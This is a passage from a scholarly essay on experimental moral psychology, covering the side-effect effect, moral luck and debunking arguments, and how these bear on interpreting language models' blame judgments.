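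The difference in the chairman's case was small. In a larger repetition with 431 people, participants rated the harm 4.96 out of 7 when it broke the standard and 4.42 when it didn't, a gap of about half a point. In the ordinary chairman case, Uttich and Lombrozo found that people rated the harm 5.3 and the help 1.4, a gap of 3.9. They reply that people still applied their own norm against environmental harm in both new stories, which would explain why both ratings were above the midpoint. That is reasonable, but it means the experiment confirms part of the effect and leaves the size of the rest unexplained.

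In a second experiment, which reversed the norms completely, 96 students imagined being an assistant to a superhero or a supervillain and judged an employee called Bob. In one supervillain story, Bob robs a bank with a neurotoxin, knowing that traces of it will make the townspeople ill. In the other version, he knows the traces will make them healthier. He doesn't care either way. The superhero stories produced the usual asymmetry. In the supervillain stories it disappeared, and the helpful side effects were rated slightly more intentional than the harmful ones.

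This is evidence against any account on which people's own disapproval directly drives their answers, since the students still thought that making people ill was bad. But they were told to answer as the villain's assistant, so they may have imagined the assistant's disapproval as well as the villain's rules. Knobe's theory can accommodate that, because a villain's assistant would expect Bob to favour harm.

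A deeper problem for the inference account is that the chairman says outright that he doesn't care about the environment. Readers of either version should already be fairly sure of this, so his decision adds little evidence. Uttich and Lombrozo could answer that people learn more from what someone does than from what he says, but even if we know that the chairman doesn't care, he need not have aimed at the harm. The account explains well why people think worse of him in the harm version, but less well why they use the word "intentionally" to express this.

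### Costs, salience and what would have happened anyway

Machery suggests that the asymmetry has little to do with morality. In his view, people think that anyone who accepts a drawback to gain a benefit does so intentionally. Someone who pays extra for fast delivery, for instance, pays the extra intentionally even though she would prefer not to. The environmental harm is a drawback that the chairman accepts to make a profit. The environmental benefit is a bonus, so he does not have to accept it in the same way.

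However, she pays the fee to get the parcel sooner, so paying it is a means, not a side effect. A better example is a side effect she puts up with, such as a noisy van outside her window. Calling the harm a cost to the chairman is also odd, because he says he doesn't care about it. Machery's account works best if the people judging him count the harm as a cost by their own standards. But the account then doesn't easily explain the industry-standard experiment, in which the same harm seemed more intentional when it broke a norm, unless breaking the norm is a further cost.

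Two studies in *Reversing the side-effect effect* (Robinson, Stey and Alfano, 2015) suggest that context can reverse the pattern. The stories contained two conflicting norms, and the direction of the effect depended on which was more prominent. This supports accounts based on norms, but it complicates the claim that people are tracking a moral fact, because drawing attention to a norm doesn't change how important it is.

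In *Contextual dependence of the Knobe effect*, Houlihan, Xiao and Phillips (2024) varied three things across eight stories: whether the side effect was good or bad, whether the agent broke a norm, and which side effect would have occurred if the agent had done nothing. They found the usual asymmetry when agents broke a norm and a good result would have happened without them. When a bad result would have happened anyway, agents who followed a norm and produced a good result received more causal credit than usual. An experimenter who always makes the harm a departure from the normal course of events may therefore mistake a special case for a general rule. The reported ratings were of causation, however, so they do not show that judgments of "intentionally" reverse in the same way.

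### What the theories predict for new stories

The theories agree about the chairman because they were all developed to explain his case, but they differ on others. Suppose an unjust law forbids hotels to admit members of a minority. A hotel owner installs a booking system to raise profits, knowing that it will illegally give rooms to minority guests. He says he cares about neither the law nor the guests. The side effect breaks a bad norm and has a good result.

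The table gives each theory's prediction for this case and three others. In the second, the chairman says he deeply regrets the harm but needs the profit. In the third, a company breaks a harmless colour convention. In the last, the respondent blames the original chairman before saying whether he acted intentionally.

| Theory | Did the owner break the unjust law intentionally? | Effect of regret on the chairman's harm | Is breaking the colour convention more intentional than following it? | Effect of blaming the chairman first |
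| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The wish to blame distorts the answer | Mostly no | Less intentional | No | Little |
| "Intentionally" conveys blame | Mostly no | Less intentional | No | Much less intentional |
| Moral judgment belongs to the concept | Mostly no | Less intentional | No, unless it covers other norms too | Little |
| Knowingly breaking a norm is enough | Yes | None | Yes | Little |
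| Breaking a norm reveals the agent's mind | Yes, if the law gave him a reason to obey | Somewhat less intentional | Yes | Little |
| Accepting a cost is enough | Yes, if he risks a penalty | None | Only if breaking it has a cost | Little |

The existing human results for the last two columns favour the norm-based theories, since people respond to conventions and do not change their answer after assigning blame. If a model judged the result good but still called the hotel owner's act intentional, it would be hard to argue that the model was confusing intention with badness. It would be following a rule about norms that many people could defend.

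The first and third theories make nearly the same predictions, although only one of them calls the effect a mistake. To separate them, a researcher could make the chairman unpleasant in a way unrelated to the program, for example by adding that he cheats at cards. If a model then rated the environmental harm as more intentional, that detail would be affecting its answer, which is an error on every theory here. It would also be an error if the model rated the harm as more intentional because the chairman had broken an irrelevant rule, such as the office dress code. *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias* reports five experiments with 2,688 people in which breaking even a silly or unrelated norm made an agent seem more of a cause of an outcome.

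Defining "intentionally" in the prompt gives an even clearer test. If it means "as a goal or as a means", the correct answer is "no" for both the harm and the help. If it means "knowingly", the correct answer is "yes" for both. A model that still answers differently for harm and help is making a mistake, because the prompt has settled what the word means. A model that does so only when the word is undefined may just be using its ordinary meaning.

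### Blame without the label

Even if the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally, he may deserve much more blame for the harm than praise for the help. People have a duty to avoid serious harm they can foresee, and someone who knowingly ignores that duty deserves blame whether or not he aimed at the harm. Praise usually requires a good motive. The chairman who helps the environment would have started the program even if it had no environmental benefit, so he deserves little praise.

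This reasoning never uses the word "intentionally". It also fits the German survey, in which a large gap between blame and praise remained among people who gave the same answer about intention. The gap between a model's blame and praise ratings is therefore poor evidence of bias, and training the model to make them equal could make its moral judgments worse.

Calling the damage intentional can still cause harm. Suppose a model summarises the chairman's case for a lawyer and writes that he "intentionally" damaged the environment. In a legal system that reserves the word for results a person aimed at, this would mean that he aimed at the damage, which is false, and it might support a more serious charge. Writing that he knew the decision would damage the environment and went ahead anyway would be accurate under every theory of the word, and would still give the lawyer the facts that make him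 blameworthy.

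## Is it a mistake to blame the unlucky more?

A more careful description of what the chairman knew and did can settle much of the argument about "intentionally", but not the argument about the two drunk drivers. Everyone agrees on what John and Paul did, but people disagree about whether John deserves more blame because his car hit a pedestrian.

*The Problem of Moral Luck* traces wide interest in the puzzle to papers that the philosophers Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams published in 1976. Nagel used "luck" for anything the agent does not control. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williams expected "moral luck" to sound like a contradiction, because many people think that immunity from luck is part of what makes a judgment moral.

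The puzzle consists of three claims:

1. People are to blame only for what was within their control (the control principle), so two people who differ only in things outside their control deserve equal blame.
2. John deserves more blame than Paul.
3. John and Paul differ only in things outside their control.

The three claims cannot all be true, because the first and third together imply that the second is false. Philosophers who think that luck never changes blame reject the second claim, and those who think it sometimes does reject the first. In everyday life the third claim is often the least plausible, because a crash is usually some evidence about the driver.

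The control principle is hard to apply consistently. Suppose Carla drank as much as John and Paul and meant to drive home, but her car wouldn't start. She had no control over that, so by the first claim she is as much to blame as Paul, even though she went home by taxi. Nobody fully controls their temperament or upbringing either, so a strict version of the principle might leave nothing to blame anyone for. Williams concluded that either moral value sometimes depends on luck or it is not the highest kind of value.

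### What blame responds to

The simplest argument for blaming John and Paul equally is that anything else is unfair. Both men took the same risk with other people's lives, and Paul did nothing to earn better treatment.

A more recent argument, which doesn't rely on control, starts from the idea that to blame someone is to resent them, and that resentment is fitting when a person has shown too little regard for others. Causing an injury is not itself a failure of regard, since a sober and careful driver could cause the same injury. We resent John for his willingness to endanger strangers to get home, and Paul was just as willing.

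The philosopher Carolina Sartorio describes a man on a beach who sees a child drowning, believes he could easily save the child, and decides not to. The child dies. Unknown to the man, sharks in the water would have stopped him from reaching the child. Sartorio thinks the sharks reduce his responsibility and his blame, because his decision made no difference to the death. On the resentment view, the sharks may change what he is responsible for, but they give us no reason to think better of him, because he was still willing to let a child drown.

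The same goes for two assassins who shoot the same man. Each may have contributed more or less to the death if one bullet was enough to kill him than if it took both, depending on which theory of causation is right. It would be strange to have to settle which theory is right before deciding how much to resent them.

Someone who holds this view has to explain why so many people blame John more. One explanation is that the injury draws attention to his fault, and people then struggle to separate grief and anger from blame. Suppose the pedestrian's family hears that she has died, and an hour later learns that she is fine. Their resentment of John will probably fade, although nothing about his driving has changed. On this account, people may blame John the right amount and Paul too little, so blaming them equally doesn't have to mean blaming John less.

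The argument depends on a narrow idea of blame. If blaming John includes demanding that he pay the pedestrian's medical bills, the outcome matters, because Paul has injured nobody. But a person can owe compensation without deserving more resentment, so compensation and resentment are worth considering separately.

### To blame for more, or more to blame

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman tries to keep what is plausible in both views. In his example, George shoots and kills Henry, while Georg shoots at Henrik but fails to kill him. Zimmerman holds that George and Georg are responsible to the same degree, although only George is responsible for a death. On his view, luck changes the scope of responsibility, meaning what a person is responsible for, but not how much blame the person deserves.

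In the same way, John is to blame for driving drunk and for the injury, while Paul is to blame only for driving drunk. The second claim of the puzzle is therefore true if it means that John is to blame for something Paul is not, but false if it means that John is more to blame. People who insist that "John is to blame for that woman's injuries" may be defending the first meaning.

John can be to blame for the injury as well as for his decision to drive without deserving more blame, odd as that sounds, if the injury counts against him only because it came from that decision. The decision then accounts for all the blame he deserves.

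Zimmerman's reason for treating George and Georg alike is more problematic. He says that Georg would have freely killed someone if circumstances had been different. By that standard, Carla is as much to blame as Paul, and perhaps so is anyone who would have driven drunk if their evening had gone differently. Most people would do something terrible in some possible circumstances, so nearly everyone would deserve a great deal of blame for things they never did or even considered. Zimmerman accepts this result, but many readers will see it as a reason to reject his test.

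The resentment view avoids the problem because, on that view, blame depends only on the attitudes people actually have. Carla was willing to drive drunk, so she deserves some blame for that, but a person who never faced the choice does not. Luck in circumstances can still affect blame by shaping which attitudes a person comes to have. Someone can therefore reject the control principle as a general rule and still hold that John and Paul are equally to blame.

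### The case for counting outcomes

Other philosophers think that John does deserve more blame. Hartman's *In Defense of Moral Luck* argues that luck in results, circumstances and character can all partly determine how blameworthy a person is. Like the philosopher John Greco, Hartman distinguishes a person's moral worth from their moral record. John is no worse a person than Paul, but he has a worse record because he is responsible for injuring someone. Hartman thinks that people who deny moral luck mistakenly move from "no worse a person" to "no more blameworthy".

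The distinction explains how we can think John's night went worse morally without thinking he has a worse character. But Hartman also understands blame in terms of resentment, so he needs to show why a worse record makes more resentment fitting. If John's attitude to the pedestrian was no worse than Paul's attitude to the people he passed, it isn't clear what the extra resentment would be a response to.

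Gerald Lang imagines Akira and Dylan, who each press one of two buttons at random, knowing that either will injure innocent people. Dylan's button kills ten strangers and Akira's breaks one stranger's arm. Lang argues that Dylan deserves more blame because the results partly determine how bad the intentions were, which makes Dylan's intention worse than Akira's. Dylan's intention was worse in the sense that it is far more regrettable that he acted on it, but he and Akira cared equally little about whom they hurt.

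The defenders' best argument is that the resentment view can seem arbitrary, because it allows luck to affect blame through the temptations and opportunities people face but not through the results of their actions. Zimmerman escapes this objection because he denies that either kind of luck changes how much blame a person deserves. A supporter of the resentment view has to reply differently, by arguing that a temptation can change what a person chooses, whereas the pedestrian stepped into the road after John had made his choice. That difference gives an opponent of outcome luck a principled reason to treat the two kinds of luck differently, but it doesn't refute a defender who thinks that blame is about what people do to each other as well as their attitudes.

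### A crash as evidence

Outside thought experiments, we seldom know that two drivers were equally careless. A crash is therefore evidence about how they drove, and it can be reasonable to put more blame on the driver who crashed.

Suppose that 20% of drivers are careless, and that crashes follow 5% of careless drives and 1% of careful ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a driver was careless is

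- after a crash: (0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 0.010 / 0.018 = 56%
- after a safe drive: (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.99) = 0.190 / 0.982 = 19%.

The crash almost triples the probability that the driver was careless, while the safe drive hardly changes it, because nearly all drives are safe whether or not the driver is careful. If careless drivers deserve a 6 for blame and careful drivers a 2, a sensible respondent who knew only the outcome would give an average of about 4.2 after a crash and 2.8 after a safe drive. That is an outcome effect of 1.4 points, and it doesn't require the respondent to believe in moral luck.

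Now suppose we already know that both drivers were careless. The starting probability is 100% instead of 20%, and the formula gives 100% after either outcome:

(1 × 0.05) / (1 × 0.05 + 0 × 0.01) = (1 × 0.95) / (1 × 0.95 + 0 × 0.99) = 1.

Both drivers should get a 6. Evidence of carelessness can't justify blaming one of them more when we already know how careless each was.

Most vignettes fall between these two cases. John and Paul were equally drunk, but John could also have been speeding or looking at his phone. Nautilus' *How Considering False Histories Changes Our Moral Judgments* (2017) rules out some of these differences by describing two drivers who are equally skilled, equally impaired and take similar routes. Readers have less to infer from the ending when a story specifies more of what the agents did and knew.

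A bad outcome can also lead people to blame an agent more because it shows that he was wrong. In a 2010 study by Young and colleagues, described in Nautilus, Mitch asks his two-year-old son to wait beside a full bath while he answers the phone. People blamed Mitch more when the boy climbed in than when he stayed put, even in versions where the boy usually did as he was told and came to no harm. So people who seem to be reacting to harm may partly be reacting to the agent's false belief, in this case that the boy would wait. A false belief can be evidence of poor judgment, but it is weak evidence when the agent had good reasons for it.

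### When people compare the two agents

Kneer and Machery used a similar story to test whether people still blame the unlucky agent more when they can compare her with a lucky one. Anna and Beth each leave a two-year-old son beside a full bath for five minutes to answer the phone. Anna's son drowns, while Beth's is still standing where she left him. In one experiment, 196 people each judged one of the mothers. In another, 95 people judged both. The table gives the size of the outcome effect in each experiment (Cohen's d) and the share of people in the second experiment who gave both mothers the same rating.

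| | One mother: effect | Both mothers: effect | Both mothers: same rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| Blame | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| Permissibility | 0.26 | 0.06 | 96% |
| Punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

The effects on permissibility were not statistically significant, but the others were. Another 89 people read both stories and said whether they agreed that Anna was just as blameworthy as Beth. 87% agreed, including 60% who agreed completely. Only 52% agreed that the two should be punished equally, including 32% who agreed completely.

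The results were similar for a story about a toymaker who uses a new supplier's paint without testing it for lead, although the supplier has had problems with lead before. In the bad ending, three children die. When 320 people judged both a lucky and an unlucky toymaker, 83% blamed them equally, but only 55% gave them equal punishment.

It is less clear that comparing the agents shrinks the average effect on blame. In the bath story the reported effect fell from 0.39 to 0.24, but the test statistic for the first figure implies an effect of about 0.30, so the real drop may be small. In the toymaker story the effect was 0.33 when people saw one ending and still about 0.3 when they saw both. Researchers can tell how many people produced the effect only when each person sees both endings. A minority may have produced it in both kinds of experiment. If so, the comparison changed few minds and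 revealed how many people already ignored luck.

The effect on punishment fell from 1.07 to about 0.6 in the toymaker story, and in the flood story the effect on blame fell as well.

Kneer and Machery's results weaken one argument for moral luck, which is that we must give up the control principle because practically everyone judges John more harshly. But the results don't establish their conclusion that the puzzle of moral luck hardly arises because few people hold the second claim once they think about it. Whether John deserves more blame doesn't depend on what most people say, and the few who do hold the claim still have inconsistent beliefs to sort out. People who rate two nearly identical stories may also give equal numbers to avoid looking inconsistent.

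People's stated principles support the same conclusion. After judging the toymakers, the same 320 people considered two people who do exactly the same thing in the same frame of mind, but by chance one causes a very bad result. 83% agreed that both are equally blameworthy. Judging a concrete case first might have influenced their answers, so Kneer and Machery put the abstract questions alone to another 121 people, and about three-quarters agreed.

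### How much of the effect comes from negligence

When people see only one agent, the outcome could affect blame by changing their view of what she knew or should have known, or it could affect blame without changing either. Kneer and Machery tested this with 566 people, who each judged either Anna or Beth. The outcome did not significantly affect ratings of what the mother knew or believed about the danger. It did affect ratings of whether she should have believed that an accident was likely, which averaged 5.72 out of 7 when the boy drowned and 5.18 when he was safe. The average estimate of the risk was 59% when he drowned and 47% when he was safe.

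Anna therefore seemed more negligent because the outcome made the accident look more probable. In the toymaker story, the outcome's effect on blame was no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for negligence and probability. Kneer and Machery see this as hindsight bias, a mistake that people make when they judge one agent alone and can correct on reflection. They compare it to misreading a sentence like "The old man the boat", which looks ungrammatical until the reader notices that "man" is the verb.

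However, the different estimates of risk are not enough to prove a mistake. Suppose that a reader's knowledge of toddlers and baths is worth n earlier cases, k of which ended in an accident. One more case changes the estimated risk to

(k + 1)/(n + 1) after an accident, or k/(n + 1) after a safe ending.

The gap between the two estimates is 1/(n + 1). The bath story's gap of 11.4 percentage points is what we would expect if n were about 8. Many adults probably know more about toddlers than they could learn from eight cases, so the gap looks somewhat too large, but not absurd. The outcome had a larger effect on estimated risk in the toymaker story (0.77, compared with 0.41), which is also reasonable because readers know little about the supplier and the ending reveals whether the paint contained lead.

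The step from risk to negligence is harder to defend. Negligence depends on how risky an act looked beforehand, and Anna didn't know about the drowning when she went to answer the phone. The inference works only if readers learn something from the outcome that the agent could already have known. If the story reminds someone that toddlers often climb into baths, they can fairly conclude that Anna should have known it too. But if her son had never climbed in before and nothing suggested that he would, the drowning doesn't make her more negligent.

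Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023), in *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, defend a more charitable explanation. In their story, Peter Garmess comes home early, hears noises upstairs and kills a man in his daughter's bedroom. The man is a burglar in one version and the daughter's boyfriend, whom Garmess has never met, in the other. Only the boyfriend ending gives readers a reason to think that the man could have been innocent, and they may then decide that Garmess should have called out before he attacked. Nobes and colleagues regard this as sensible updating. It would explain why mentioning both endings reduces the outcome effect, since all readers then consider the same possibilities.

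Even if this is right, readers who blame Garmess lightly because he happened to kill a burglar have made a mistake. Like Garmess, they have overlooked the risk to an innocent visitor, which existed in both versions and which a careful reader of the burglar version would have noticed.

In their first experiment, 300 people judged Garmess on scales from 0 to 10. The table shows how much higher the ratings were when he killed the boyfriend, and how much of the difference came through ratings of his negligence.

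| | Total effect | Through negligence | Direct effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Punishment | 2.00 | 1.66 | 0.31 |
| Blame | 1.12 | 1.68 | −0.59 |
| Wrongness | 1.76 | 1.55 | 0.22 |

The direct effects on punishment and wrongness were not statistically significant. For blame, perceived negligence accounted for more than the whole effect. People who read about the boyfriend blamed Garmess slightly less than others who thought him equally negligent.

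A second experiment, with 241 people, made the endings more different. Garmess either killed the boyfriend or startled a burglar who ran away unharmed. He had a gun, a bat or no weapon. Without a weapon he only called out, and in the fatal ending the boyfriend died by falling down the stairs. People rated his negligence 6.96 with the gun, 5.06 with the bat and 1.31 without a weapon.

When Garmess was unarmed, the ending had no significant effect on blame, wrongness or punishment. This is good evidence against the idea that a bad result automatically attracts blame, because the ratings were low and had plenty of room to rise. It doesn't rule out a small effect, and an earlier study of Americans found that people blamed an unarmed Garmess slightly more when the dead man was innocent.

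As in the flood story, some people may have blamed the agent first and called him negligent afterwards. Changing the weapon shows that negligence affects blame, but it doesn't show that the outcome affects blame by changing how negligent Garmess seems. The second experiment also changed two things at once, since the man who died was innocent and the man who escaped was a criminal.

### Why punishment is different

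Punishment depended more directly on the result than blame did. In the second Garmess experiment, people also rated how severe the outcome was. Each additional point of severity went with 0.44 points more punishment, and about half of this (0.24) remained after the analysis accounted for negligence, causation and intention. Each point also went with 0.35 points more blame, but only a fifth of this (0.07) remained, which was not statistically significant.

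Most people punished Garmess heavily only if he was negligent and someone got hurt. People had applied the same rule to the driver in *They should have known better*, who steers her car through a pile of leaves that hides either some sticks or two children. Nobes and colleagues report that 3.1% of people gave her a jail sentence for running over the sticks, while 79.8% would have jailed her for at least several months for running over the children.

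This rule mostly benefits the lucky. People blame a negligent agent who harms nobody, but they punish him little or not at all. They punish a negligent agent who causes harm roughly in line with how much they blame him. If there is an injustice here, it lies at least as much in the lucky agent, Paul, escaping punishment as in the unlucky one, John, receiving it.

Unequal punishment also fits people's considered views better than unequal blame does. Among the people who judged both toymakers, those who rejected moral luck in principle distinguished less between the two men, and the correlation was stronger for punishment (−0.54) than for blame (−0.28). Many of those who punished the unlucky toymaker more were therefore applying a principle they accepted. That principle need not conflict with the control principle, because punishment can have aims besides giving people what they deserve, such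 as discouraging future harm.

The wording of a question may determine whether judgments of blame resemble judgments of punishment or of wrongness. Cushman asked how much blame an agent deserved and found that the answers depended strongly on outcomes. The later studies asked how blameworthy the agent was for a particular act, such as leaving a child alone. Nobes and colleagues suggest that people may take the first question to be partly about the harm and the second to be about the act. For example, Paul, who drove drunk but hurt nobody, is to blame for driving drunk but not for any injury. A model that rates "blame" higher after a bad outcome may likewise be answering a question about what the agent caused.

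### How to read an outcome effect

These distinctions give a rule for interpreting a higher blame rating after a bad outcome, whether a person or a model gave it:

1. **Reasonable inference.** The story leaves open how the agent behaved or what she could have known, and the outcome is evidence about it. The respondent's ratings of negligence should rise along with blame, and both increases should shrink as the story fixes more of these facts. The size matters too. In the example with careless and careful drivers, a gap of 1.4 points was justified, so a respondent with a gap of 3 points would need another reason for the rest.
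2. **Hindsight bias.** The story already fixes the agent's conduct and what she could have known, but the respondent still rates the risk or her negligence higher after the bad ending. The difference should shrink if the respondent learns the risk from an independent expert or sees both endings.
3. **A contested moral view.** The respondent rates the risk and the negligence equally but still blames the unlucky agent more. Before drawing this conclusion, a researcher should ask separately about blame for the act and blame for the result, because the respondent may only mean that one agent caused an injury.

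GPT-4's ratings of the two farm owners fit the third description, since it rated them equally negligent but put more blame on the one whose workers died. Claude 2.1's ratings suggest a mixture of the second and third. Calling GPT-4's answer a mistake would mean taking a side in the dispute between Hartman and his opponents. But if a respondent blames the unlucky person more and also says that people who act identically in the same frame of mind deserve equal blame, it contradicts itself and has made a mistake whichever side is right.

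A respondent who shows no outcome effect can also be mistaken. If we know only that two people drove home and one of them crashed, the crash is evidence of carelessness, because careless drivers are more likely to crash. A respondent who blames both drivers equally has ignored that evidence.

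## Does the origin of a model's asymmetries discredit them?

Arguments about whether John deserves more blame than Paul often end with each side reporting a different intuition. We can go further by asking why people have these intuitions. If we blame John more only because of something unrelated to what he deserves, we have less reason to trust our judgment. Someone could make the same argument about models. Raimondi and colleagues found that fine-tuning enlarges the side-effect effect, so the effect may seem to be a by-product of training that we can dismiss.

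### How a debunking argument works

Philosophers call an argument "debunking" if it undermines a belief by explaining where the belief came from. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the form:

1. Some process explains why a person believes a claim.
2. That process is "off track", meaning that it does not respond to whether such claims are true.
3. So the person is not justified in believing the claim.

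Someone who chooses a belief by flipping a coin may be right, but once she remembers the coin flip she has no reason to keep the belief. Kahane's more realistic example is a doting mother who admires whatever her son does, and would admire him just as much if he did the opposite.

The first step is harder to establish than it looks, because every belief has some causes unrelated to its truth. Einstein might never have studied physics if he had been a better musician, but this doesn't count against relativity. The off-track process has to explain the belief fully, without any role for evidence or good reasons. Even then, a debunking argument can only take away our reason for blaming John more. It can't show that John and Paul are equally to blame, and the belief that they are may also come from an off-track process.

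Kahane discusses an attempt to debunk the common judgment about the footbridge case. The psychologist Joshua Greene suggests that people recoil from pushing the man because violence at close quarters is old enough to have shaped our evolved reactions, while killing someone by pulling a lever is too recent to have done so. The philosopher Peter Singer adds that how old a method of killing is doesn't matter morally. If they are right, people's feeling that pushing is worse than pulling a lever is poor evidence that it really is worse.

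Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, extends the argument to values in general. Creatures that valued their own survival and cared for their young left more descendants, so natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. Street argues against realism, the view that some things are good or bad independently of anyone's attitudes. If selection had no connection with these independent truths, our values could match them only by luck, just as a boat setting out for Bermuda could get there only by luck if the wind and tides steered it.

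A vindicating argument also starts from the origin of a belief, but its premise is that the process that produced the belief responds to the truth. Most people accept such an argument for eyesight, because an animal that sees a cliff where there is one is more likely to survive. In the moral version, which Street calls the "tracking account", our ancestors did better because they could recognise what they really had reason to do. She prefers a simpler explanation, in which moral judgments helped our ancestors by prompting useful behaviour. For example, judging that we should return favours encourages cooperation whether or not the judgment is true.

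### Punishing accidents as a way of teaching

The psychologists Justin Martin and Fiery Cushman explain our reaction to bad luck by the purpose of punishment. Martin's dissertation, *The Adaptive Logic of Moral Luck* (2018), argues that people punish to change behaviour, and that this makes punishment sensitive to accidents. In *The World* (2015), Cushman gives the example of a child, too young to talk, who accidentally spills milk on the carpet. He says a parent who doesn't look upset has missed a "teachable moment". Cushman suggests that the instinct to punish accidents evolved before people had language to explain what had gone wrong.

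Cushman told the Harvard Gazette (2009) that punishment could also teach other people when to "watch out". For example, people who hear that a driver went to prison for running over two children hidden in a pile of leaves will probably avoid driving through leaf piles.

Some of the evidence fits this explanation well. In Martin's experiments, accidental outcomes affected how much people punished someone but had almost no effect on whether they chose that person as a partner. *To Punish or to Leave* (Martin and Cushman, 2015) describes punishment as a way to change a partner's behaviour and ostracism as a way to avoid the partner. People choosing a partner want to know how that partner will behave in future, and one unlucky accident reveals little about that.

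People also punish accidents less when the agent had no control over what he did. For example, punishing someone for dropping a plate during a seizure would teach him nothing (the example is from the project's grant record on Grantome). But this finding supports the theory less strongly, because anyone who thinks people deserve punishment only for what they control would also expect it.

*Why we forgive what can't be controlled* (Martin and Cushman, 2016) reports a stranger result. In one of its stories, a doctor can treat a patient's hearing problem with either of two treatments, one with a 66% chance of full recovery and the other with a 33% chance. If the treatment fails, he can publish a prestigious paper, so he has a selfish reason to choose the worse one. He chooses the better treatment, and it fails. In another version, he has to use the better treatment because the patient is allergic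 to a medicine that the other one requires. People punished agents who had freely chosen the right action more than agents who had been forced into it, even though they rated the free agents' characters more highly. Martin and Cushman conclude that having a choice made these agents seem more of a cause of the bad result.

It is hard to believe that the doctor deserves more punishment because he chose the better treatment. Punishing him wouldn't teach a useful lesson either, since he should make the same choice next time. People may be following a rough rule, such as punishing anyone whose free choice leads to harm, which works well enough in ordinary life but gives the wrong answer here. This is a reason to be cautious about what the same rule implies for John.

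According to the debunking argument, people are inclined to punish John more because punishing accidents helped to teach care. They would have this inclination whether or not unlucky people deserve more punishment, so it is not evidence that John does. The philosopher Neil Levy offers a different evolutionary explanation in *Dissolving the puzzle of resultant moral luck* (2016). He thinks that we evolved to treat harm as evidence about an agent's state of mind, and that this is why the intuition is so hard to correct. If so, we may go on treating the injury as evidence against John even after reading that both drivers had the same state of mind.

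Both explanations are speculative. Experiments on how people punish today can be consistent with an evolutionary history without proving it. Kahane points out that a debunker doesn't need to know the exact history, as long as some history of this kind is likely. But the evidence should at least make such a history more likely than the alternatives.

More seriously, the argument may discredit too much. Evolution can also explain why people blame those who mean harm. One of Street's own examples of a judgment that selection favoured is that deliberate harm is a reason to shun or punish the person who did it. Avoiding such people is useful whatever they deserve. Someone who dismisses outcome-based blame because it evolved, but still trusts the judgment that intentions matter, needs to explain why the two should be treated differently. Kahane makes the same complaint about philosophers who use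 evolution against their opponents' intuitions but not their own. According to *Debunking Debunking's Debunkers*, the philosopher Katia Vavova argues that evolutionary debunking works only if it leads to scepticism about everything.

Kahane also notes that these arguments assume realism. A process can miss the moral truth only if that truth is independent of our attitudes. If what John deserves depends on the attitudes we would hold after careful reflection, the evolutionary origin of those attitudes is no objection to them. But people's first reactions could still be wrong by this standard. When Kneer and Machery let participants compare the lucky and unlucky agents, most blamed them equally, which suggests that careful reflection would favour equal blame.

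### Does usefulness justify blaming the unlucky more?

In *Empirical Vindication of Moral Luck* (2019), the philosopher Victor Kumar draws the opposite conclusion from the teaching function, which he takes to support the practice of treating unlucky people more harshly. His *The Problem of Moral Luck* introduces the puzzle as a clash between reactions to cases and an abstract principle.

The obvious objection is that a useful practice can rest on a false judgment. Good eyesight is useful because it is accurate, but punishing accidents could make people more careful even if unlucky people deserved no extra punishment. Suppose the police falsely announce that Paul has killed a pedestrian, and drunk driving in the town falls by half. The announcement has saved lives, but Paul is no more to blame than before. Likewise, the benefits of blaming John more don't show that he deserves it.

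Someone who shares Kumar's conclusion could reply that desert depends on our practices. On this view, people deserve blame if they break rules that we have good reason to enforce, and the effects of the rules are part of that reason. The lie about Paul is then not a counterexample, because a good system of rules would forbid false accusations. This reply answers the objection, but it relies on a controversial theory of desert that the psychological evidence doesn't establish.

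Even with that theory, the evidence supports unequal punishment better than unequal blame, because the experiments on teaching mostly measured punishment. Unequal punishment may also be less useful now than it once was. A parent can't explain to a baby why spilling milk is bad, but a court can explain to Paul why drunk driving is dangerous and fine him before he hurts anyone. Cushman himself suggests asking whether it would be fairer to focus on intent.

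This defence is harder to apply to language models, because giving a fictional farm owner a high blame rating in an experiment doesn't teach any real farmer to prepare for floods. If teaching justifies the extra blame for a bad outcome, a model's rating needs some other justification.

### What a model may have copied

Suppose developers fine-tune a model on answers that people approve of, and it begins to blame unlucky agents more. It may have copied a human error, such as hindsight bias, or an insight, if Hartman is right that outcomes affect how much blame people deserve. Or it may have learned only to use stronger language, because raters liked answers that condemned a death forcefully.

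*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) hypothesizes that alignment training produces "moral ventriloquism", in which a model learns the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally lies behind it. Some of the models in that study gave sophisticated justifications for choices that reflected much simpler moral thinking. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) raises the related risk that rewarding good moral arguments in training may favour arguments that merely sound good.

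Copying a judgment does not by itself discredit it. Most people know that 7 × 8 = 56 because a teacher told them, and they are right to believe it if the teacher is reliable. A copied judgment about blame can likewise be as sound as the human judgment it came from, but it adds almost no independent support to that judgment.

The philosopher Derek Parfit makes a similar point about evolution in a passage Kahane quotes. He argues that if we would all have some attitude even if it were unjustified, the fact that we all have it is no reason to think it justified. Likewise, a model trained to agree with people would agree with them even if they were wrong. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines a parallel argument that a model's reports of experience are no evidence of consciousness if training on human descriptions of experience fully explains them.

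A simple calculation shows how much copying weakens the evidence. Suppose that most people say John deserves more blame, and that we think there is a 50% chance that they are right. With probability c a model copies their answer. Otherwise it judges for itself and is right with probability r. The probability that it agrees with people is

- c + (1 − c)r if people are right
- c + (1 − c)(1 − r) if people are wrong.

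If the model never copies people's judgments and is right 80% of the time, its agreement raises the probability that people are right from 50% to 80%. If it copies them in 95% of cases and is right in 80% of the rest, it agrees with people 99% of the time when they are right and 96% of the time when they are wrong, so its agreement raises the probability only to 51%.

A model's disagreement with people is more informative than its agreement. The model that usually copies human judgments disagrees with people 1% of the time when they are right and 4% of the time when they are wrong, so a disagreement lowers the probability that they are right from 50% to 20%. Real disagreements are weaker evidence than this, because a model may have misread the story or copied a minority view, such as that of philosophers who reject moral luck. But a considered disagreement can still be more informative than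 another agreement.

### What a training history can show

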